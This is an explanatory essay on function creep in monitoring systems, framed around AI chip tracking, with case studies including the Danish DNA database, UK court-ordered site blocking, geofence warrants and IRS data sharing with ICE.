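# Why monitoring systems outgrow their purpose, and which causes would act on AI chip tracking

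## What function creep is and how to test for it

Function creep is the spread of a monitoring system beyond its original purpose, often by steps too small for anyone to debate. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* points out that governments introduced driving licences to make traffic safer, and that the licences gradually became an official proof of identity. Writers on surveillance and data protection mostly use the term as a warning. Anyone deciding whether to build or renew a system needs something more exact, because some systems spread a long way and others hardly spread at all. Governments now face that decision over tracking AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

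### Five ways a system can widen

A monitoring system is any arrangement that collects data about people or things so that somebody can act on the data. Five facts describe it, and they fit on one sheet of paper: what data the system collects, about whom, who holds the data, who may use them, and for what. The use named in the founding law, contract or announcement is the declared purpose. Any other use of the system or its data is a secondary use. A system can widen along each of the five dimensions:

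1. What it collects. In the 1960s Swedish telephone surveillance registered the numbers people called from landlines; today it can follow a mobile phone's position minute by minute, writes Naarttijärvi in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022).
2. About whom. Denmark opened a police DNA database in 2000 for people charged with a short list of serious crimes, and by 2017 the police could register anyone charged with an offence that carries 18 months or more in prison, according to Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*.
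3. Who holds it. By 2004 the Danish police also held perhaps a couple of hundred DNA profiles from unsolved crimes in other countries.
4. Who may use it. US prescription-monitoring databases began as tools for prescribers, and state laws later opened them to law enforcement, as *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* recounts.
5. For what. An employer that controls entry to its site can turn the same system to tracking attendance, an example from Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*.

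In the attendance case, the purpose can change while the employer, the workers and the gate records stay the same. In most real cases, several dimensions change together over some years.

### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep" to criticise particular systems, but the law scholar Koops wrote the first paper on the concept itself, *The concept of function creep* (2021). Koops defines it as any "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The early years of the Danish database, which Bøge and Lauritsen reconstruct, make this dense definition easier to follow.

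A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it could do. The digital-ethics glossary entry *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which could crush a skull but is meant for hitting nails. In the Danish case the proper activity was fairly clear, because politicians had debated the database for six years, primarily as a tool against homicide, sexual assault, arson and battery, and had never discussed burglary. In other cases people may disagree about what a system is for, and the glossary entry rightly raises the question of who decides. The declared purpose is the best available substitute for the proper activity because it is written down and dated.

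"Imperceptibly transformative" describes a change in kind that looks like more of the same at each step. In the autumn of 2000, police on the Danish island of Bornholm wanted to stop a run of burglaries. A new laboratory technique let them extract DNA profiles from saliva on the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars tended to leave behind. The rules barred the police from registering a person charged with burglary, but not from storing unidentified traces from a burglary scene. So the police had the traces stored, took a blood sample from each person they later charged with burglary, and compared it with the database without adding it to the register.

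Early in 2001 one suspect's sample matched four stored traces, and the investigation ended in 44 counts of burglary and theft. Most other districts then adopted the method. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all the other profiles in the database combined. The police had followed the letter of the rules, but a tool meant for catching murderers and rapists was now used mainly to catch burglars. Parliament extended registration to burglars in 2005, when the practice was already routine.

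"Contestable" means that people could reasonably object to the change and ought to have had the chance. The word "therewith" means that the change is open to dispute because its size escaped notice. That lack of notice distinguishes creep from innovation. Koops is concerned partly with the new function and partly with the failure to acknowledge it as a transformation that calls for discussion. If the Danish parliament had debated and approved searches for burglary cases in 2000, the police could have run the same searches without function creep.

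Koops also treats the term as a move in an argument. A person who calls something function creep describes it, but also asserts that its apparently straight course has changed direction and calls on others to discuss the change. Much of the term's force comes from the word "creep", which Koops says connotes slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. Some related concepts describe change without this call for discussion, including ratchet effects, in which a change is easy to make and hard to undo, and reverse adaptation, Langdon Winner's name for the habit of fitting one's ends to the means at hand.

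### The dispute over the word

One objection to the word "creep" is that it condemns in advance reuse that may be sensible. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, calls the phenomenon "an inherent feature of innovation". Researchers who use mobile-phone records to promote public health have a benign purpose, but *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* concedes that they are engaged in function creep. Kornweitz adds a case in which reuse exposed a harm. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a system that scores patients' health risks, though it was not built for such analysis. They inferred patients' race, which the algorithm did not include as a variable, and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

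The reply is that calling a change function creep only means it should be debated. Koops's modest remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is that the people responsible for a system should assess it regularly and, if its function shifts, argue why the change is "in line with what the system is supposed to do", with limits where needed. The health researchers could meet that demand. Prins regards creep as part of innovation but ends up close to Koops's position, also wanting governments to be open enough that citizens can check how officials have weighed the interests at stake.

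The reply works as a reading of Koops, but it fits less well with how many people use the word. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of the literature on COVID-19 surveillance, counted 30 works that raised some form of creep. It found that their discussions were largely speculative and usually relied on earlier episodes, such as the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks. Such precedents are a reason to look closely at a system, but they cannot settle whether it will spread.

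Kornweitz objects to the word "creep" from the opposite side, arguing that it makes repurposing sound like a lapse in a process that designers otherwise control, when repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally work. The main example is the UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients. When the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics and defence firm, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. Koops's definition does not cover this case, because the system's activity had not changed, but the danger to the workers was real. A careful description of a system therefore has to cover both who has access today and who could plausibly gain it. Some expansions stall for years, however, so Kornweitz goes too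 far in treating creep as the normal state of affairs.

### Why an existing system attracts uses that nobody would build it for

A small inequality helps to sort the uses that are likely to take hold from those that are not. It is a bookkeeping aid and not an empirical law, and nobody can measure its terms precisely. Let *b* be what a use is worth to the people who decide on it. *F* is the fixed cost of building the system. The marginal cost, *c*, is the extra cost of one more use once the system exists, and *p* is the political and legal price: the lawsuits, hearings, lost votes and bad press that the deciders must expect. Before the system exists, a use is worth pursuing on its own account only if

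*b* > *F* + *c* + *p*

Once somebody has built the system, *F* is a sunk cost, money that no later decision can recover. It drops out of the comparison, and the use need only satisfy

*b* > *c* + *p*

Suppose, using invented figures, that building a monitoring system costs 100, each use costs another 1, and the political downside is equivalent to 4. A use worth 10 would not justify building the system, because it would have to be worth more than 105. Once the system exists, the same use only has to be worth more than 5. Function creep comes from uses between those two thresholds, which are worth too little to justify building the system but enough to add to an existing one.

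Both *b* and *p* are judged from the point of view of the officials who decide. Harm to the people being monitored counts only if it leads to a lawsuit or scandal for those officials. The inequality helps predict what officials will do, so a use can pass the test and still be a bad idea.

The terms also help to explain why the Danish database quickly took in burglary traces, which were cheap to add, but was slow to connect to the databases of other EU countries, which cost more. Seven countries signed a treaty in Prüm, Germany, in 2005, and under the plan that followed, police forces across the EU would be able to search one another's databases by August 2011. Some member states had no database, and several governments struggled to find majorities for the necessary laws. The national profile formats overlapped only in part, which risked false matches, and much of the home-grown software needed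 replacing. Bøge and Lauritsen describe a network that was still only partly working five years after the deadline. Most of the countries had already paid for their databases, but *c* and *p* remained high.

Expanding a monitoring system can become politically easier over time without any dramatic event, because each accepted step becomes a precedent for the next. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping against foreigners it could not deport and believed to be members of terrorist organisations, usually no more than three people a year. Official committees in the late 1980s refused to widen the exception. The government widened it in 2007, after the attacks in the United States, London and Madrid, and Naarttijärvi shows how the government cited the old exception as proof that the new powers were not unprecedented.

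Engineers cannot keep *p* from falling on their own. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for tracing AI agents in China, concedes that an authority allowed to trace agents for serious crime may start tracing them for administrative infractions or civil disputes. The design can require a legal order for each trace, but that helps only while the list of acceptable orders stays short. The paper calls this a governance risk that no protocol can remove.

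A driver is a lasting cause that makes secondary uses more likely, no matter who is in charge. Five drivers matter here, and each affects a different part of the inequality. The core of the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's cost argument about slippery slopes is that *F* drops out of the sum.

| Driver | Effect on the inequality | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Removes *F* | Has somebody already paid for the parts that a new use would need? |
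| Stored data that is cheap to query | Lowers *c* | Does the system keep its data, and what does one more search cost? |
| Agencies with an interest in a wider mission | Raises *b* for the deciders, who also count budget, staff and standing | Who would gain from a new use, and can they authorise it? |
| Adjacent threats | Adds new uses with a high *b*, and lowers *p* where they resemble accepted ones | Which neighbouring problem could the same data help with? |
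| Weak public visibility | Lowers *p* | Would outsiders learn of a new use, and how soon? |

### The order of work

Testing for function creep starts with a dated baseline that records the five facts about the system and the source of each. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares the state of each welfare system at successive points in time instead of classifying it once, and any judgement about creep needs the same kind of record. One of the paper's cases shows why the record should be made early. Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, by a single administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

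The baseline should include the use limits, meaning the binding rules on what the data may be used for, by whom and for how long. Officials can loosen these while the declared purpose stays the same. Naarttijärvi calls this a safeguard rollback and distinguishes it from creep. When Sweden's signals-intelligence agency gained access to fibre-optic cables in 2008, the government kept the police from directing the collection. In 2013 it let them direct it, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 it replaced that condition with a rule against using the material within criminal investigations. Some limits are also vague. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids further processing of personal data in ways "incompatible" with the original purposes, but Kornweitz observes that it is not always clear which purposes are incompatible,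 and that broad security mandates can override the rule.

The next step is to answer the five questions in the table, with evidence for each answer. The terms add up and one large term can outweigh the rest, so simply counting the answers that point towards creep would mislead. A firm legal bar, for example, can hold back a use even when the data are free, and expensive software can do the same even when every agency wants the use. The answers have to be weighed separately for each candidate use. Courts could apply a similar list after the fact. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes a "bounded function creep test" in which judges examine the original legal basis, the nature of the new use, its statutory authority, the limits on access and retention, the effect on rights, and the oversight.

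The last step is to predict the next likely expansion precisely enough that a later observer can tell whether it happened. The prediction has to specify what data is involved, whom it is about, who holds it, who will use it and for what purpose. "The database may be abused" is too vague to check. In the autumn of 2000, someone who had read the Danish rules and knew about the new laboratory technique could have predicted that police forces would start to store DNA traces from burglaries, and could have checked this within months.

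## Sunk investment: why a system already paid for attracts new uses

The first of the five questions was whether somebody has already paid for the parts a new use would need. People often say that a system spread because so much money had been spent on it. This can mean three different things, each with a different remedy.

### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose, with invented figures, that a port authority pays 10 million for a system that scans containers for smuggled weapons, a use it values at 12 million. Later the customs office asks to check the same scans for untaxed cigarettes, a use worth 0.5 million, and the port's planners ask to count containers with them, a use worth 0.2 million. The extra software and staff would cost 0.1 million for the cigarette checks and 0.05 million for the counting. The two new uses together would not have justified building a 10-million system,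 but now that it exists, the port gains 0.55 million by agreeing to both.

That decision is sound, since only the marginal cost still counts. Economists call the underlying saving an economy of scope: one organisation can produce several things together for less than it would cost to produce each separately. If *C* stands for total cost and *x* and *y* for two outputs, the condition is

*C*(*x*, *y*) < *C*(*x*) + *C*(*y*)

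The saving comes from sharing an input, here the scanners, that one use doesn't use up. It can also grow when one use adds something that later uses can share. If customs starts an archive of images for its cigarette cases, a later search for stolen cars can use both the scanners and the archive for free. The saving ends when the uses start to compete, for example when cigarette checks hold up the lorries.

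Suppose someone proposes a further use worth 0.1 million that would cost 0.3 million. An official who compares its value with its marginal cost will refuse. Another may make the sunk-cost error and agree because the port has already spent 10 million and ought to have more to show for it. A manager whose budget depends on the number of scans may also agree, as may a vendor who charges by the scan, because they gain from the new use while the port loses 0.2 million. We call this utilisation pressure.

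| Explanation | What makes new uses more likely | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | A low price for adding a use | Uses spread where extension is cheap and stop where it is dear; a donated system spreads as readily as one the agency bought |
| Sunk-cost error | A large sum already spent | Officials keep adding uses that lose money; a donated system spreads less |
| Utilisation pressure | Targets, fees or bonuses tied to volume | New uses bunch before budget reviews and contract renewals; managers report searches and not results |

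Officials' statements seldom show which of the three motives led to a decision, because all three sound like "getting value from our investment". Comparing agencies is more informative, especially when some bought a system and others received it through a grant.

The history of traffic cameras offers a little evidence about vendors. A Dutch company introduced the first speed camera in 1964, and it grew out of a rally driver's efforts to measure speed on a racetrack. *Photo Radar Enforcement* (Askland, 2015) links the later spread of speed cameras to budget deficits and to contractors who promised windfall profits. That helps explain why governments bought cameras, but not why they would find new uses for the ones they had. Vendors of police licence-plate readers, discussed later, have a more direct interest in new uses.

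### Volokh's cost-lowering slope

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses the marginal-cost argument to show how voters can end up with a policy most of them would have rejected at the start. Its example is a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. In the modest version, A, the police record over the tapes every day and do not link the cameras to face-recognition software. The larger version, B, adds face recognition and a permanent archive.

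Out of every 100 voters, 20 oppose cameras altogether, 20 want A but not B, and 60 prefer B but would accept A. In each of the two pro-camera groups, 30 per cent think a camera network costs too much. A therefore wins the first vote with 56, 14 from the people who want only A and 42 from the people who prefer B. B would have lost at that point, with 42. The government then buys thousands of cameras, wires them up and protects them from vandals. A few years later someone proposes B at no extra cost. The 18 supporters of B who had objected to the price no longer have a reason to, and B wins with 60.

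Nobody in this example changes their mind about privacy or treats A as a precedent. The losers are the 20 voters who wanted A and nothing more. The slope exists only if between about 17 and 37.5 per cent of the pro-camera voters mind the price, so that a majority likes the larger system but would not pay for it from scratch. Below that range, B would win at the first vote and A would make no difference, and above it, A would lose as well.

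Volokh applies the same reasoning to obstacles other than the price of equipment. A small school-choice programme that works may reassure voters who doubted that the government could run a large one. With a gun register, the government would know whose homes to search if it later banned guns, and the register may also supply the "probable cause" that US judges require for a search warrant. Lawyers made a similar point to Congress in 1942 about withholding tax from wages, arguing that taxes that are easy to collect tend to grow.

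None of this proves that any real system spread for that reason. Confiscation did follow gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it. The article avoids case studies because it is so hard to show what would have happened without the first step. Court cases help a little, since judges have to write down their reasons.

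### A child-abuse filter and a piracy site

In 2004 BT, the UK's largest internet provider, launched a filter called Cleanfeed to keep its customers from reaching images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplies a list of web addresses that contain such images and updates it twice a day. According to a July 2011 post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, routers divert traffic bound for any server that hosts a listed page to a second machine, which refuses requests for the listed pages and lets the rest through. Cleanfeed is a monitoring system because it checks where customers are going online. Until 2011 BT used it only against child-abuse images.

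Newzbin was a members-only site that collected links to pirated films, music and games. It closed after six Hollywood studios won a copyright case against its operator in 2010, but a nearly identical site, Newzbin2, opened at the same address, run by unknown people who seemed to be outside the UK. The studios then sought an injunction against BT, according to *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), a report by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Section 97A of the UK's copyright act lets the High Court issue an injunction against an internet provider that knows people are using its service to infringe copyright. The studios' draft order let BT comply simply by using Cleanfeed.

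BT argued against an injunction, saying it would be the "thin end of the wedge" and lead to hundreds more, according to Silicon UK. On 28 July 2011 Mr Justice Arnold nevertheless ruled for the studios in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*. BT had declared that it could prevent other abuse of its network and could not now deny that ability. It also profited from the service that the pirates used, so the expense "can be regarded as a cost of carrying on that business". Arnold thought the cost "would be modest and proportionate", according to a mailing-list post, *Sky blocks Newzbin, important legal and technical questions need answering*. He considered the block justified "even if it only prevented access to Newzbin2 by a minority of users".

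The final order of 26 October 2011, reprinted in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), gave BT 14 days to block Newzbin and confirmed that using Cleanfeed would be sufficient. *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (Arnold, 2014), a later judgment by the same judge, notes that BT had estimated £5,000 to set up the block and £100 for each update. BT had bought Cleanfeed for a six-figure sum and had spent as much again on renewals and upgrades. The estimated cost of setting up the new use was therefore at most a twentieth of the purchase price.

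The case separates the three explanations unusually well. BT, which had paid for the filter, opposed the new use, so neither the sunk-cost error nor pressure to keep the filter busy can explain it. The studios and the judge had no money invested in Cleanfeed, but they cared that it already existed and would cost little to extend. The court considered the new use at a three-day public hearing, so this first step was not imperceptible in Koops's sense.

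The order had other reasons besides the low cost of extending Cleanfeed. The legal power dated from 2003, before Cleanfeed, and the studios could not reach the people who ran Newzbin2. Still, the government dropped the purpose-built alternative. The Digital Economy Act 2010 contained separate powers to block copyright-infringing sites, but the regulator Ofcom doubted that they would be effective. Six days after the judgment against BT, the government announced that it would not bring them into force.

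The other large providers complicate the story. Arnold's 2014 judgment describes how each of them carried out the copyright orders that followed:

- Virgin modified its child-abuse filter.
- TalkTalk left its child-abuse filter alone and used a system it had bought in 2009 for parental controls.
- Sky already had a child-abuse filter, but in 2011 it spent another six-figure sum on a system solely for copyright orders.
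- EE used a service supplied by BT, separate from its own child-abuse filter.

Only two of the five providers, BT and Virgin, reused the filter they had built against child-abuse images, and in 2012 BT bought a second blocking system for a seven-figure sum. The existing filter made the first blocking order easy to grant. Once the courts required blocking, some providers were prepared to pay for new equipment.

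### How site blocking has grown since 2011

In the 2011 judgment Arnold wrote that he did "not anticipate a flood of such applications", because he expected rights-holders to concentrate on the worst offenders. By February 2014 film studios, record companies and the Premier League had obtained orders against 41 websites. By that autumn they had applied for blocks on 36 more, and Arnold still did not consider this a flood.

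The 2014 case extended blocking from copyright to trade marks. The owners of Cartier and Montblanc asked for blocks on six sites that sold counterfeit goods. No statute provided for this, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. His reasoning on cost was close to the marginal-cost argument: the providers "already have the requisite technology at their disposal", they had bought much of it for other reasons, and one more order would cost them relatively little. The providers answered that the court should consider the combined cost of all the orders. Arnold agreed, and was troubled that the claimants had confirmed some 46,000 infringing sites, but granted the orders "after some hesitation". The providers' objection was sound, because judging new uses one at a time can overlook how much they cost in total.

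UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports that the Supreme Court decided that year that rights-holders must pay the providers' costs of carrying out such orders. By then the courts had blocked more than 500 websites, according to a commentary quoted in vLex's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corpn v Newzbin Ltd*. The ruling moved part of the cost of each new order onto the applicants, but the orders kept spreading. Sky, a defendant in 2014, later obtained an order of its own. TorrentFreak's *Sky's Enhanced High Court Pirate IPTV Blocking Order Closes Loopholes* reports that Sky can send other providers the addresses of pirate television servers for blocking in real time.

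Blocking orders were next used against sites selling medicines. CMS's *Pulling no punches* describes an order against four sites that sold fake versions of Novo Nordisk's drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, apparently the first blocking injunction aimed at counterfeit and unlicensed prescription medicines. On 23 June 2026 the High Court added seven sites and gave Novo Nordisk the power to add more. Matheson's *Courts deploy dynamic blocking order to combat counterfeit medicines* explains that the company may now decide for itself whether another site meets confidential criteria, and direct six providers to block it, without returning to court. The system therefore has a wider range of users as well as purposes. Some combinations of the criteria might involve only regulatory or criminal wrongdoing, and not the company's own intellectual property. According to Solicitors Journal's *Novo Nordisk v BT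 and others*, the judge admitted being sceptical of this at first but found the arrangement sound in principle.

The 2026 order removes one of the largest parts of the marginal cost of blocking, because Novo Nordisk no longer needs a new application for each site. In 2014 Arnold could name only three restraints on trade-mark owners: the need to gather evidence, the cost of applying to court and the cost of monitoring the sites afterwards. An unopposed copyright application then cost about £14,000 per website, nearly three times BT's estimate for setting up a block.

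Part of the growth came from blocking working better than the 2011 judgment required, rather than from sunk investment. In the first Novo Nordisk case, the court noted that blocking orders cut UK visits to a site by 98 per cent on average, according to D Young & Co. Rights-holders therefore had more to gain from each order, and might have pressed for blocking even if every provider had needed new equipment.

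### Systems that the explanation does not fit

Sunk investment isn't needed to explain uses that the designers planned from the start. Kornweitz, who sees repurposing as normal, argues that people build algorithmic systems to be multifunctional. This is easy to check for a particular system by seeing whether the original business case counts the benefits of the later uses. BT used the blocking system it bought in 2012 both for court orders and for parental controls. If BT bought it with both in mind, neither use shows a system outgrowing its purpose.

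Sunk investment is a strong driver only when the existing system was expensive compared with what the new use is worth. Otherwise, the people who want the new use can buy their own system. A separate six-figure blocking system was a small purchase for Sky, whose annual operating costs exceeded £6 billion. A national network of sensors would be much more expensive to duplicate, so there would be a stronger reason to reuse an existing one.

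Some systems keep to their original purpose after they have been paid for, and governments abandon others outright. TalkTalk had run its child-abuse filter since 2006 and spent a six-figure sum upgrading it in 2014, but still used it for nothing else. The UK cancelled its identity-card scheme in 2010 and destroyed the register the following year. Such cases count against the sunk-cost error as an explanation. They are consistent with the marginal-cost argument, because an official who ignores the money already spent will close a system once its uses are no longer worth the running costs and the political trouble.

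### Signs to look for, and what a contract can change

Spare capacity is the easiest sign to check. An investigator can ask how much of the storage, computing power and staff time the declared purpose needs, and why the agency bought the rest. Full capacity gives only limited protection against new uses. Light Blue Touchpaper reports that when BT told the court in 2011 that Cleanfeed had limited capacity, the judge treated this as a possible problem for later injunctions but no obstacle to the first. To find less visible kinds of capacity, an investigator can use Volokh's checklist, which covers what information, tools, experience and legal power a proposal would give the government, and which later actions each would make cheaper.

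Utilisation targets appear in performance plans and annual reports, typically as counts of searches or alerts with no figure for what they led to. Vendor add-ons appear in price lists, free trials and lists of functions built into the equipment but not yet switched on. Switching on such a function may cost almost nothing, so it belongs in any forecast of the next expansion.

A buyer can deliberately keep the cost of adding new uses high. Volokh mentions buying cameras that are incompatible with the technology the larger scheme would need. This works only until someone replaces the cameras, and it may also rule out improvements that would serve the declared purpose. If the agency pays the vendor per search, the vendor gains from every new use. Under a flat fee, the vendor gains nothing from extra searches, but they also cost the agency nothing. A reasonable compromise is a flat fee that covers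 only the declared purpose, with a separate purchase and a public decision for any new function.

Removal dates can help, depending on what they remove. In the 2014 trade-mark case, Arnold added a "sunset clause", provisionally set at two years, after which the blocking orders would lapse unless the providers agreed to continue them or the court extended them. The clause forces a review of each use but leaves the filters in place, so the next order costs as little as the last. For a new use to have to justify the original cost again, a contract must require the agency to remove the equipment or delete the software.

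That cost returns when the equipment wears out, and secondary uses can then decide whether it is replaced. Suppose that the port's scanners need replacing for another 10 million, and that weapons checks are now worth only 9.5 million. The system should close if it is judged on its declared purpose alone. But the cigarette checks and container counts add 0.7 million in value and 0.15 million in costs, so renewal is worth 0.05 million more than it costs, because of two uses that could never have justified the system by themselves. A buyer can guard against this by requiring the declared purpose alone to justify every renewal, unless the legislature has openly added the other uses to that purpose.

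## Stored data that is cheap to query

Unlike equipment, stored data do not wear out, so their owner never has to decide whether to pay to replace them. A ten-year-old record takes up no more space than it did when it was new, and an official can search it for a purpose nobody had in mind when the agency collected it.

### How data differ from equipment

Many agencies can use the port's stored images at the same time, whereas customs officers and planners could share the scanners only until their uses conflicted. Economists call goods like these images non-rival. The port can also give another agency a copy and keep its own, which makes sharing easy to agree to and very hard to reverse. Investigators can also use the archive to examine a container that passed through before anyone suspected its owner, which they can't do with a scanner alone.

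The ability to look back gives data a value before anybody has a use for them. Let *s* be the cost of keeping a year's records and *q* the chance that a later use turns up, with *b*, *c* and *p* as before: the worth of the use to the officials, its marginal cost and its political price. Keeping the records pays if

*q*(*b* − *c* − *p*) > *s*

If the records fit on a $10 memory stick and their possible use would be worth $50,000 after its costs, keeping them is worthwhile when the chance of needing them is better than 1 in 5,000. Few officials could be sure the chance is lower than that, so agencies tend to keep what they have. Officials weigh the risk of a leak only to the extent that they expect to be held responsible for it.

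### From a bus fare to a routine search

Suppose bus passengers in a large city pay by tapping a card, making a million taps a day in total. The bus company needs a record of each tap to charge the right fare. Police searches of these records become routine in five steps, and each step reduces a different obstacle to searching.

| Step | What happens | Cost that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The card reader logs the card, the stop and the time | Observing the passenger, since the record is a by-product of the fare |
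| Retention | The company keeps the log after settling the fare | Collecting again; at 100 bytes a tap, a year takes up only 36.5 gigabytes |
| Indexing | The company sorts the log by card number and links cards to names | Searching, since nobody has to read through 365 million taps to find one person's |
| Outside access | The police get a login, where they used to write letters | The clerk's time, and the delay |
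| Routine querying | Police software looks up every new suspect automatically | The officer's time, and the need to decide that a search is worthwhile |

Charging fares requires only the first step and perhaps a few weeks of the second, in case a passenger disputes a fare. But there can be good reasons for the later steps too. An index by card number, for example, helps the company refund people who lose their cards. By the end of the chain *c* is close to zero, so only *p* keeps the police from running any search that might be of some use to them.

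### The price of following someone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated how far the price of following someone continuously and in secret had fallen. They calculated what various methods would cost federal agents, based on a case in which US police had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days.

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
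|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars with one agent each | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The phone companies' fees date from August 2009, and the estimate of $50 an hour for an FBI agent dates from about 2013. The figures cover only marginal costs, so they exclude the price of the cars and devices. They also exclude the time agents spend studying the results. The ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. The cost of one month of five-car pursuit would have paid for 770 months of GPS tracking, or 6,160 months at Sprint's rate.

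Suppose that four weeks of tracking has a 1 in 20 chance of solving a case. Solving the case must then be worth at least 20 times the cost of the tracking. For the car team that is about $3.7 million, which limits the method to suspected terrorists, murderers and the heads of drug rings. For the GPS device it is $4,800, which an ordinary burglary could justify. At Sprint's rate it is $600, so the theft of one good bicycle could justify tracking if money were the only obstacle.

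This result changes when the time agents spend studying the data is included. At ten hours per month of data and $50 an hour, the threshold rises to $14,800 for GPS and $10,600 for the Sprint phone, but hardly changes for the car team. When data are this cheap to obtain, most of the cost is the time spent reading them. Software that reads the data can then make more cases worthwhile than any further fall in the price of the data.

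Bankston and Soltani wanted courts to restore some of the protection that high costs used to provide. In the GPS case, Justice Samuel Alito had written that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical ones, because long surveillance was difficult, expensive and therefore rare. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique should count as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. That rule would require constitutional limits on GPS tracking but not on the beeper. They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary.

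All the methods in the table track a person the police already suspect, and only from the day tracking starts. To find out where someone went last month, the police need an archive of past locations, which Google had.

### Google's location history

Phones regularly sent their location to Google if their owners had switched on its Location History setting. The law-firm page Versus Texas' *Chatrie v United States* gives the precision as about 20 metres, far finer than phone-mast records. Police who have a place and a time but no suspect can use a geofence warrant to find out from such an archive which phones were there.

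A robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Detectives obtained a warrant for data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the robbery during a one-hour window around it. According to the trial court's 2022 opinion, Google first handed over data on 19 accounts without names, then records covering a longer period for nine of them, and finally the identities of three account holders, including Okello Chatrie.

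Google disclosed in 2021 that US authorities had sent it 982 geofence warrants in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020, nearly a twelvefold rise in two years. Google had been storing location histories long before 2018, so the archive alone cannot explain the timing. More likely, detectives learned of the technique from one another, as Danish police did with DNA from cigarette butts. Because Google already held the data, each force could adopt the technique without buying anything.

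Google then moved location storage to users' own devices, so it no longer holds an archive it could search for the police. The privacy site I Am Not the Product dates the move to 2023 and says Google stopped responding to geofence warrants altogether in 2025, while Versus Texas says the change took place over 2023 to 2025. The change does not bind other companies, and Microsoft, Yahoo, Uber and Snap still store location data on their servers.

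The US Supreme Court held in the Virginia case on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain such data, so the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches applies. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users do not give up their privacy by "doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An earlier case, *Carpenter v. United States*, had covered days or months of phone-mast records. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the new question was whether the protection extends to a few hours of data held by a technology company.

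The police therefore need a valid warrant. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the court did not decide whether the Virginia warrant was valid, and left lower courts to decide what probable cause and particularity require when a warrant names a place but no person. The police in this case already had a warrant, so the ruling will restrain geofence searches like this one only if those courts set demanding conditions. For now, it affects anyone who hoped to get such data without a warrant.

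### Tax and health records in immigration enforcement

A bigger test of the driver began in 2025, when two US agencies opened their records to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. One was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. Raymond (2026) recalls in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that after the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the IRS from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies unless they met strict conditions. One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, and the information may go only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

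The IRS and ICE signed an agreement in 2025, and ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS handled the request. The IRS mainly compared the name and taxpayer number in each entry with its own files. If both matched, it released the address it held without checking the one ICE had supplied. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, which the IRS treated as a postal code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS released 47,289 addresses to one ICE employee, 42,695 of them by this method.

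ICE therefore submitted about 27 names for every address it obtained, which makes sense only when a query takes almost no work. If an IRS official had spent ten minutes on each name, the job would have taken more than a hundred working years. The statute's conditions had kept *c* high by requiring somebody to look at each case, and the matching program removed that work.

The courts have distinguished between the agreement and the way the IRS carried it out. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement, finding that the tax code probably lets the IRS disclose an address on a proper request. On 8 September the same court upheld an injunction against the matching procedure, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The court said the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the code, and faulted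 the IRS for not requiring a real address and for not limiting who received the results.

A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already has. An appeals court heard the government's challenge to that order on 7 October. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the judges repeatedly suggested the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's private tax returns.

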